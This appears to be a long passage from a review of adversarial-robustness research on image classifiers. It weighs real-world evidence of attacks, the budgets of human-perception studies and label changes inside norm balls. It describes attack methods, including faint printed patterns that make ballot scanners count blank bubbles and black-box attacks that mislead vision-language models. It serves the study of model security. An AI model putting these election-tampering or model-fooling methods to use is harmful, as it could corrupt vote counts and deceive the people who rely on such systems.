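Gilmer and colleagues described their scenarios as sketches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of real attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company with a deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the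 detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data.

The researchers examined 100 of the pages more closely, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, while 23 had a blurry logo, 20 had cropping, 16 left out the company's name, and 13 had no logo. Some pages combined several of these changes. Most are easy to see, but a victim who doesn't have the genuine page open beside the fake may not find them suspicious.

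Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last, so the query counts left out much of the human effort the attacks took. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

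Deployed systems can also make it harder to find a weakness by trial and error. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the system delays its verdict. An attacker has to get past every layer, while a test of robust accuracy usually examines one model.

This evidence supports the view that attackers prefer low-effort methods, but it is weaker evidence about whether they ever use subtle ones. The company's sample contained pages that its detector was unsure about, so it would miss any page that the detector confidently accepted. And no one can tell from a blurry logo whether the attacker blurred it on purpose. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense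 Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese on the lack of concrete evidence that real network intruders use gradient attacks.

An attacker can also search for small changes without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and AutoAttack's fourth attack works much the same way. So even if attackers don't compute gradients, their changes may still be small and hard to see.

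### Replies from defenders of the norm ball

Much of the criticism applies only to papers that claim to improve security, not to other reasons for running worst-case tests, such as finding rare failures. Gilmer and colleagues agree, and suggest that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning. They say that the paper that introduced FGSM treated norm-bounded changes as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones, and that the best solutions had not done so by 2018.

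Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both that paper and the critique, disagreed with the argument about the test set attack. In his view, the overall number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM examples make up a tiny share of all possible inputs, but an attacker can compute one in a single step. Designers should therefore estimate how often attackers will be present and weigh the two kinds of accuracy accordingly.

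If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a model's expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model presumably has a robust accuracy close to zero. The leading robust model is 5.8 points less accurate than that model on ordinary images and 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it does better overall if p is more than 5.8/(5.8 + 73.7), or about 7%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a chart with a similar threshold, 7.1%, for an earlier defence. However, the calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball. If they instead use a method that works equally well on both models, the ordinary model is better at any value of p.

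The other reply is that an observer does limit the attacker in some settings. Since 2025, two studies of voting have examined such a setting in detail.

### Paper ballots

Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper, and a scanner decides whether each bubble is blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked what could happen if the scanner used machine learning and an attacker had compromised the company that prints the ballots. The attacker prints a faint pattern inside the bubble beside a favoured candidate, so that the scanner reads the bubble as marked when the voter should see it as blank.

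This threat model fits the standard rules unusually well. The attacker has to start from a blank bubble, and voters handle the ballot before the machine reads it, so a visible pattern could expose the attack. White-box access is plausible because the latest federal voting guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. The bubbles are also meant to be identical, so the attacker can use one pattern on many ballots.

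The attack can change a result even if it usually fails. If the voter left the race blank, the favoured candidate gains a vote. If the voter chose the rival, the scanner sees two marks and returns the ballot, and some voters submit it anyway, in which case it counts for neither. Let b be the share of voters who leave the race blank, w the rival's share, and q the share of double-marked ballots that end up uncounted. To cancel the rival's lead m, the attack has to succeed on a share of ballots equal to

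m / (b + q·w).

Suppose that 12% of voters leave the race blank, 45% choose the rival and 43% choose the favoured candidate. If q is 0.3, the attack has to succeed on 7.8% of ballots. Mahmood and colleagues give an example with the same blank share, 2-point lead and q, in which the attack works on 10% of ballots and the favoured candidate wins. (Their vote shares don't add up to 100%, but the corrected shares used here give the same winner.) A robust accuracy of 90%, far above anything on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, would therefore not protect this election. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, assume that officials discard every double-marked ballot. This sets q to 1 and lowers the required share to 3.5%, plus a margin for chance.

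Very large scores masked the gradients in several of the networks, so standard attacks at first failed on them, even though nobody had tried to defend these networks. Mahmood and colleagues solved this by attacking the difference between the two scores.

#### How the experts set the budgets

Mahmood and colleagues used their own judgment of what a voter could see to set L-infinity budgets of 8/255 on screen and 16/255 on paper. Kamal and colleagues asked six US election security experts to review printed examples of six attacks on four models, each at six strengths. Each expert picked the level of noise they considered undetectable. The study used the most common choice for each attack across all the models: 16/255 for L-infinity, 20 for L1, 2 for L2 and a single pixel for L0.

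Pooling the answers hid a large difference between models. Every expert chose an L-infinity budget of 4/255 or 8/255 for CaiT, a transformer network, and 16/255 or 32/255 for ResNet-20, a convolutional network. The attack produces a different pattern for each model, and some patterns are evidently easier to see than others of the same norm.

#### What printing does to the attack

A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which distort the attacker's signal, and scanning distorts it further. Mahmood and colleagues added a network that removes printing noise before classification, because without it accuracy on unaltered bubbles fell below 90%. Before printing, the 16/255 attack made all six of their models misread every blank bubble. After printing, a simple linear model still misread all of them and CaiT misread 86%, but the other four misread between 0% and 16%.

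Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples. The table shows robust accuracy at two of the pooled budgets. Half the test images were blank bubbles and half were filled, so a score near 50% usually means the model read every bubble, blank or filled, as a vote.

| Model | L-infinity budgets the experts chose | L-infinity 16/255, on screen | L-infinity 16/255, printed | L1 20, on screen | L1 20, printed |
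|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 8/255 to 16/255 | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 8/255 to 32/255 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 16/255 to 32/255 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 4/255 to 8/255 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

VGG-16 and ResNet-20 failed completely against the L-infinity attack on screen but resisted it completely on paper. This is an exception to the argument that a model that fails inside the ball will also fail against a realistic attacker, because the printer can't reproduce every change in the ball. On screen, the L2 attack was strongest or tied for strongest on all four models, while on paper the L1 attack was strongest on every model except the linear one. Printing may offer less protection in future, since the attacks in both studies weren't designed with it in mind.

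The pooled budget makes the L-infinity attack on CaiT look more dangerous than it is. CaiT's printed accuracy was 99.9% at 4/255 and 97.0% at 8/255, the most that any expert allowed for that model. The attack worked well only at 16/255, a budget at which the panel's choices imply people would see it. The L1 attack is more worrying. Five of the six experts chose a budget of 4 for CaiT, and its printed accuracy there was 74.6%. If all the errors were on blank bubbles, the model misread about half of those bubbles.

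The ballot studies are therefore a serious answer to the challenge that Gilmer and colleagues set, although the threat is still hypothetical. Both studies attacked common research models rather than a model from a real tabulator. When Mahmood and colleagues wrote, no manufacturer had a machine certified under the latest guidelines, so the classification methods were not yet public. Even if no voter noticed anything, an audit of the paper ballots could reveal a wrong result. It would also arouse suspicion if many voters had to ask for a second ballot.

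### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Documented incidents would be the best evidence of whether the standard rules describe a real threat. An incident would show that they do if the attacker relied on a change that people couldn't see and a visible change would have failed. A wider search that again found only crude methods would strengthen the opposite view, especially if it covered inputs that models had confidently misclassified as well as those they were unsure about.

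Without incidents to study, researchers could test deployed systems to find out whether an attack's success depends on its visibility. For ballots, they would need a classifier from a real tabulator, patterns designed to survive printing, and ordinary voters who don't know to look for noise. If voters reported the stronger patterns but missed weaker ones that still changed the count, the attacker really would have to limit visibility, and the experiment would also measure how large the budget should be. If voters missed the strong patterns too, even this attacker would have little need to stay inside a small norm ball.

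## Can people see changes inside the norm ball?

Most researchers adopted the norm ball without checking what people notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured changes to images with a norm. Half of those used a norm because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception well, and the rest gave no reason. Several groups have since shown people altered pictures and asked what they saw. At a budget of 8/255, the share of altered pictures that viewers caught ranged from about a quarter to more than four fifths, partly because the researchers asked in different ways.

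### Hits, false alarms and chance

Suppose a viewer has to pick out the altered pictures in a set of 100, half of which are altered. The hit rate is the share of altered pictures that the viewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered pictures flagged. A suspicious viewer might flag 40 altered pictures and 30 unaltered ones, for a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 60%. A cautious viewer might flag 25 altered pictures and 2 unaltered ones, for rates of 50% and 4%. The cautious viewer is the better judge despite having fewer hits, because they classify 73 pictures correctly and the suspicious viewer only 60. Someone who couldn't see the changes would get about 50 right however often they said "altered", so chance level is 50%.

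Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. The value of d′ is 0 for someone who can't tell the pictures apart, about 0.6 for the suspicious viewer and about 1.8 for the cautious one.

### Three studies at the usual budgets

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them five versions of ten bird photographs, one picture at a time. Each photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, appeared once unaltered and once at each of four L-infinity budgets (1, 2, 4 and 8/255). The changes came from attacks on either ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. Before starting, participants saw examples altered at 8/255 and 1/255, each with an unaltered picture.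 They almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most changes at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

False alarms were probably uncommon, because people almost always missed the changes at 1/255. Four fifths of the pictures were altered, and a participant who flagged every picture would have had a perfect hit rate, but would also have flagged the ones at 1/255.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found much lower hit rates in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, makes a vision-language model describe a picture as if it showed something else. Participants labelled 50 photographs, half of them altered. They flagged 27.4% of the altered ones at a bound of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, averaged over ten groups of unstated size.

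Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images at 16/255 pass a human check. However, these viewers were very reluctant to call an image altered, and did so for only 6.9% of clean images at 8/255 and 2% at 16/255. Their d′, which measures sensitivity separately from this reluctance, was about 0.9 at 8/255 and 1.9 at 16/255. Sensitivity therefore doubled, while the share of altered images they caught rose by only about half. Under the bell-curve model used to calculate d′, equally sensitive viewers with no bias toward either answer would get about 67% of answers right at 8/255 and 82% at 16/255.

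Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used photographs of faces in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*. Their attack, HAAD, adds noise meant to stop an image generator from learning a person's appearance. At each budget, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs, with the original and altered photographs side by side, and had to say which was altered or that both were the same.

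| Study | Task | People | Pictures | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Flag altered pictures, shown singly | 330 | Birds, 224 × 224 | most flagged | over 80% flagged | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Flag altered pictures | ten groups | Photographs from an attack competition | not tested | 27.4% flagged | 42% flagged |
| Xu and colleagues | Pick the altered picture of a pair | 26 | High-resolution faces | 35.0% correct | 60.8% correct | 88.3% correct |

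Xu and colleagues treat the 35% at 4/255 as chance performance, because picking one of three answers at random gives 33.3%. But every pair contained an altered picture, so "both the same" was never correct. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so every time would have scored 0%.

Estimating how many changes people saw therefore requires an assumption about how they answered when they saw none. Let s be the share of pairs in which they saw the change. If they answered "the same" for all the other pairs, their accuracy was s, so s is 35%. If they guessed among the three answers, their accuracy was s + (1 − s)/3, which equals 35% when s is 2.5%. People may have seen anywhere from 2.5% to 35% of the changes. The number of "same" answers would narrow this range, but Xu and colleagues report only the overall error rate. At 8/255, the same two assumptions give a range of 41% to 61%, so people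 saw a good share of the changes at that size.

### Why the results differ

No study varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanations are partly guesswork. People who saw single birds seem to have done better at 8/255 than people who saw pairs of faces, even though seeing the original beside the altered picture should help. Showing each bird five times may have made up for the missing original, since participants could compare the versions from memory.

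Expectations probably mattered as well. The bird study taught people what the noise looked like and then showed them mostly altered pictures, and both encourage people to flag more pictures. But this can't fully explain the difference, because even if the false-alarm rate in that study was as high as 20%, d′ at 8/255 would still have been about 1.7, nearly twice the value for M-Attack-V2. People in all three studies knew they were looking for changes, so someone who wasn't looking would presumably notice fewer.

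The pattern of the noise strongly affects how visible it is. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. All 40 were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 most altered.

| Attack | Average change per value (limit 0.063) | Share of its pictures picked |
|---|---|---|
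| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 30% |

The shares have to average 50%, so they rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them. The two attacks that used less of their budget were harder to spot. But AnyAttack was by far the easiest to spot, even though SSA-CWA made larger changes on average. The election experts who judged ballot noise likewise accepted larger budgets for some networks' patterns than for others.

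Resolution may also matter. Fine noise in a large, sharp photograph can blur together before it reaches the eye, whereas enlarging a small picture enlarges every altered pixel. That would fit the lower scores on faces, but it also means the results may not apply to CIFAR-10, whose pictures are smaller than any used in these studies. People in the bird study began to notice most changes at roughly 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet.

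### Looking for a norm that fits

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a change must be before people notice it. They enrolled 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant started from a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. They could return to the original at any time. The study tested ten kinds of change on each photograph. Two followed the noise patterns of FGSM and PGD, and the other eight moved a chosen set of pixel values toward the middle of the brightness range.

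If people judged similarity by a norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be the same distance from the original in that norm. Sen and colleagues found a way to test every norm of the usual family at once. If a change moves s values by a steps each, its p-norm is

a · s^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives L1, p = 2 gives L2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. Two changes that move the same number of values should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever p is.

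Changes to the same number of colour values became visible at different strengths. On the cat, people noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 steps out of 255, but the median rose to 62 when the 288 values were scattered across the picture. On the panda, a change to all three colours of 96 random pixels became visible at 31 steps, while a change to only the red value of 288 random pixels took 57.5. L0, which counts the changed values, fails for the simpler reason that it ignores how strong the change is.

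For the panda photograph, the median just-noticeable FGSM change had an L1 norm of 1,068,581 on the 0–255 scale. That averages about 4 steps for each of the photograph's 268,203 values, in line with the bird study. But when every value moved toward the middle of the range, which lowers the contrast, people typically noticed only at 9.5 steps. Most participants could therefore see some of the noise inside an L-infinity ball of 8/255, a usual budget, but would have missed a loss of contrast with the same L-infinity norm.

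Three alternatives also failed: a version of the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance, the distance between a network's internal activations, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern. The activation distance did especially badly on adversarial noise. For the macaw, the just-noticeable PGD change had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. This is to be expected, because the attack targeted the same network and was designed to disturb what it computes. Of all the measures, the norm with p = 3 varied least across the just-noticeable pictures, but it still varied considerably.

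Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) reported results more favorable to L2 in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people rated 360 altered photographs, also 299 by 299 pixels, each beside its original, on a scale from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The altered photographs were made from 12 originals using six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, at five strengths each. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the photographs matched the ranking by average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement.

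| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a measure modelled on human vision | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fezza and colleagues used only noise from gradient attacks, at strengths from invisible to obvious, so a measure could score well by tracking the overall amount of noise. Sen and colleagues chose changes that would rank differently under different norms, and studied only the threshold of visibility. L2 may well put similar kinds of noise in the right order even if there is no single L2 budget below which all changes are invisible. The poor result for L-infinity is a bigger problem for the field, because the best-known benchmarks use that norm.

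### What researchers now claim about visibility

Some recent authors describe the visibility of adversarial changes more carefully than the early papers did. In *RAID* (2025), Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues made 216,000 adversarial images to test detectors of AI-generated pictures, at budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255 on images of 256 by 256 pixels. They call attackers' changes "often imperceptible", and their formal definition requires only that a change not significantly corrupt the image. A stronger claim would be hard to defend at 32/255, because the volunteers who compared faces picked out 88% of the altered ones at 16/255.

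Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that only the norm budget and a small human study constrain their changes. Their results also show why attackers would want a larger budget. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 increased M-Attack-V2's success rate from 57% to 98% of images against Grok 4.7, and from 20% to 69% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Other papers rely partly on similarity scores. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, for example, uses LPIPS to compare an attack with cropping and JPEG compression. Such scores show roughly how large a change is, but people might notice noise and overlook a slight crop with a similar score.

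Xu and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.986 for one version of their attack at 4/255, where 1 would mean identical pictures. They also report a signal-to-noise ratio of 59.95 decibels, which is harder to believe because it implies a typical change of about a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale. An attack with a budget of four steps would normally make much larger changes.

### A test with a margin for imperceptibility

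Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) designed a more rigorous test in *SCOOTER*. Finding no difference between the ratings of real and altered pictures doesn't prove that people can't tell them apart, because a small or careless study would also find none. The test therefore counts altered pictures as imperceptible only if the data rule out any difference in ratings larger than a fixed margin.

Participants first have to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further items check that they are paying attention. A change passes only if separate tests reject both the possibility that real pictures are rated, on average, more than 0.2 points above altered ones and the possibility that they are rated more than 0.2 points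 below. This standard is strict enough that a change that went unnoticed in most pictures but lowered the ratings of the others by two points could pass only if those others made up fewer than 10% of the altered pictures.

Fazlija and colleagues collected 34,600 ratings from 346 people for six attacks that recolour or redraw photographs without any norm limit on the pixels. All six failed, although earlier work had presented such attacks as imperceptible. The subtlest, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, while the real pictures shown alongside averaged 0.59, a gap more than five times the margin.

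The ratings of real pictures also fell, from about 1.0 in the studies of more obvious attacks to 0.59 in the AdvPP study, apparently because viewers shown subtler changes became suspicious of every picture. This drop is larger than the margin, so an altered picture's rating means little unless the same people also rated real ones.

Software measures were a poor substitute for the participants' ratings. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, and even the most consistent of them rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those ratings.

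None of the six attacks was norm-bounded, but the same design would work for attacks that are. Researchers could alter photographs of several sizes, including CIFAR-10's, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, using several attacks because their patterns differ. For each size, the largest budget that passes with every attack would be a measured limit. At roughly £215 per study, thirty combinations of attack, budget and size would cost about £6,500. SCOOTER's participants know that some of the pictures are altered, so a pass would be strong evidence that people can't see the change without the original for comparison. A failure would be harder to interpret, because people who weren't looking for changes might still miss them.

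## Does the right label stay the same inside the norm ball?

Robust accuracy relies on the assumption that the oracle label stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not people can see the change. On MNIST at the usual budget, this assumption fails for about a fifth of the digits researchers tested. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it seems to fail for several percent of images, though that estimate comes mainly from one small study.

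### Budgets that are certainly too large

With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so no model can exceed 10% robust accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues raised this case because an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper had tested only FGSM, which doesn't search for the grey square.

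The same reasoning applies whenever the balls around two images with different labels overlap, because no classifier can give the shared images both labels. At least half of MNIST's images lie within an L2 distance of 9 of an image of a different digit, and the image halfway between two such images is within 4.5 of each. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network still had quite good accuracy against PGD at an L2 budget of 4.5, but remarked that changes of this size could confuse even a person. It isn't obvious that a good classifier should keep the original label everywhere in a ball that large.

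### Close in norm, different to people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether changes as large as those used in earlier work could make people mislabel an image. They recruited 399 people online and had separate groups label the original images, versions altered to fool only a network, and versions altered to fool people as well. Participants never saw two versions of the same image, so they couldn't work out the answer by comparing them.

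For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. For the other two norms, an attack on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also lowered the structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered image and the original. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
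|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals, so they evidently saw a different digit. On CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from about 4.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which suggests many pictures had become unclear.

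The CIFAR-10 changes were also much larger than today's benchmarks allow. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit of 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is a little over three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

### Why no single budget works

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* explains why a better choice of budget can't fully solve the problem. For an image x with label y, let O be the oracle label and let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that would lead people to give a different label:

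ε\*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that O(x + δ) is a label other than y.

Images that people can't label at all don't count here. A ball smaller than ε\*(x) may therefore still contain pictures that nobody could recognise.

Suppose that the nearest image people would read as another digit is 0.3 away from an image of a 7, while the same 7 moved one pixel to the side is 0.9 away. Training with a budget of 0.25 does nothing to ensure that the model reads the shifted 7 correctly, and training with a budget of 0.35 teaches it to mislabel the other digit as a 7. In general, let ε\*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would label differently. A budget below ε\*(x) can leave errors on harmless changes outside the ball, while a model that keeps its answer throughout a larger ball must be wrong somewhere inside it. A distance that matched people's labels perfectly would avoid this problem,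 but building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The right label can also change inside the norm ball when a photograph shows a small object. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible. A model robust to every change of that size would have to give the goldfinch and pineapple pictures the same label.

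### How often people relabel MNIST digits

The same paper measured how often labels change, using an attack meant to change the label people give an image rather than a model's prediction. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, the attack searches the training set for images of other digits, shifts or rotates them slightly, and picks the one closest to the original. The L0 version then tries changing different groups of the pixels where the two images differ, and its successful examples changed about 26 pixels on average. The L-infinity version always uses its full budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

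Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of evaluators gave the digit the same new label.

| Attack | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These rates limit what a model that always agreed with people could score on the benchmark. At 0.3, such a model would change its answer on at least 21% of the digits. The benchmark would count each change as an error, so the model's robust accuracy would be at most 79%. Mądry and colleagues' network still scores 88% after years of public attacks, so it is probably too robust at this budget, although the 79% is based on only 100 digits and could be off by about eight points either way. At 0.4, the hand-made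 examples imply that a model that always agreed with people would score about 12%.

The researchers then tested models on the digits that people had relabelled. At 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of these digits, and Mądry and colleagues' network gave it for none. Every robust model they tested did worse than the ordinary one at both 0.3 and 0.4. Even training at budgets below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to these examples.

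Even a correct proof that a network's label stays the same inside the ball can guarantee the wrong label, if the ball is large enough to change the digit people see. One network provably keeps the original label on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated examples at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance.

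A network can learn such answers without losing accuracy on ordinary test digits because MNIST is so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4, although a bright image isn't necessarily an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but at large budgets they still agreed less often than the ordinary network did.

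### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer a more optimistic view. On four datasets, they measured the L-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

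| Dataset | Budget in their comparison | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, images from different classes are more than twice the budget apart, so the balls around them don't overlap. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is nearly seven times the budget.

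Yang and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An image that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. They conclude that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict on such data, and that the trade-off between them comes from current training methods.

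But this classifier is right only if the original label is right throughout the ball, and we can't infer that from the distances between existing images. In MNIST, the classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 don't overlap, yet people relabelled 21% of the digits after changes of that size. The distances between classes didn't account for these altered digits because the dataset contains only a small sample of the images that people can recognise. If a picture of a cat is gradually changed into one of a dog, people stop seeing a cat at some point, but we can't work out where from the distance between the two pictures.

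Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples, not every image that could occur. Even if all natural photographs were separated in the same way, an attacker could still create an unnatural image between them. The result shows that a model could in principle score 100% on the benchmark, but some of its answers could still be wrong.

Class separation also poorly predicts the best budget for training. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training budget less than a fifth of the value calculated from class separation. On simple two-dimensional data, the best budget was about twice the calculated value.

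### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

The main evidence on whether labels change at 8/255 comes from the developers of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, first asked how far larger models and more training data could raise robust accuracy. They trained 233 combinations of model and dataset, and fitted formulas to the loss under attack. With training images as good as real ones, one of the formulas is

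L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Both fractions shrink toward zero as N and D grow, leaving a loss of 0.48. A second fit converts loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to about 90% accuracy. They estimate that reaching human performance through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

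The limit and the compute required both depend on the choice of formula. A more flexible formula leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same conversion translates to a limit of 87%, so no amount of scale would reach human performance, which the paper estimates at about 90%. With synthetic images of the quality that one of the paper's best generators produced, the remaining loss is 0.56 and the limit is about 84%. All these limits are extrapolations, since the best model trained in the paper reached only 74%.

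#### The images that beat the model

Under AutoAttack, the best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled all of these attacked images and rated their confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 280 of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the model and most raters gave the same wrong answer. In one of them, a horse had acquired features of a dog. The other invalid images were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

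Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273. The model was right on 7,371 of these, so its accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The calculation of human accuracy assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the model got right. People correctly labelled an average of about 1,675 of the other 2,629, so their estimated total is 9,046 out of 10,000.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
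|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the 90.46% is close to the limit their formula predicts, and conclude that a perfect score is impossible. The match may be partly luck, because the predicted limit varies a lot with the formula. Yang and colleagues' classifier also shows that the geometry of the test set doesn't rule out a perfect score. The human study suggests that a model could reach 100% only by giving some answers that people would reject.

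Invalid images account for only 28% of the model's failures. With them removed, the model still fails on about a fifth of the images.

#### How reliable the 727 is

All three human raters belonged to the research team, knew the dataset, and knew that the images came from attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues call the small number of raters a limitation. GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the images correctly, so its vote made little difference to how many images counted as valid.

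Some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The raters' average accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. They therefore misread about 15% of the originals if the drop is relative, or about 11% if it is in percentage points. A fairer count would include only images that people labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

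Other limits of the study bias the estimate downward. AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the model, and nobody searched the balls for images that would fool people. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model got right either, and some of their balls may contain points where people would change their answer but the model wouldn't. In the MNIST experiments, researchers looked for points of this kind and found many.

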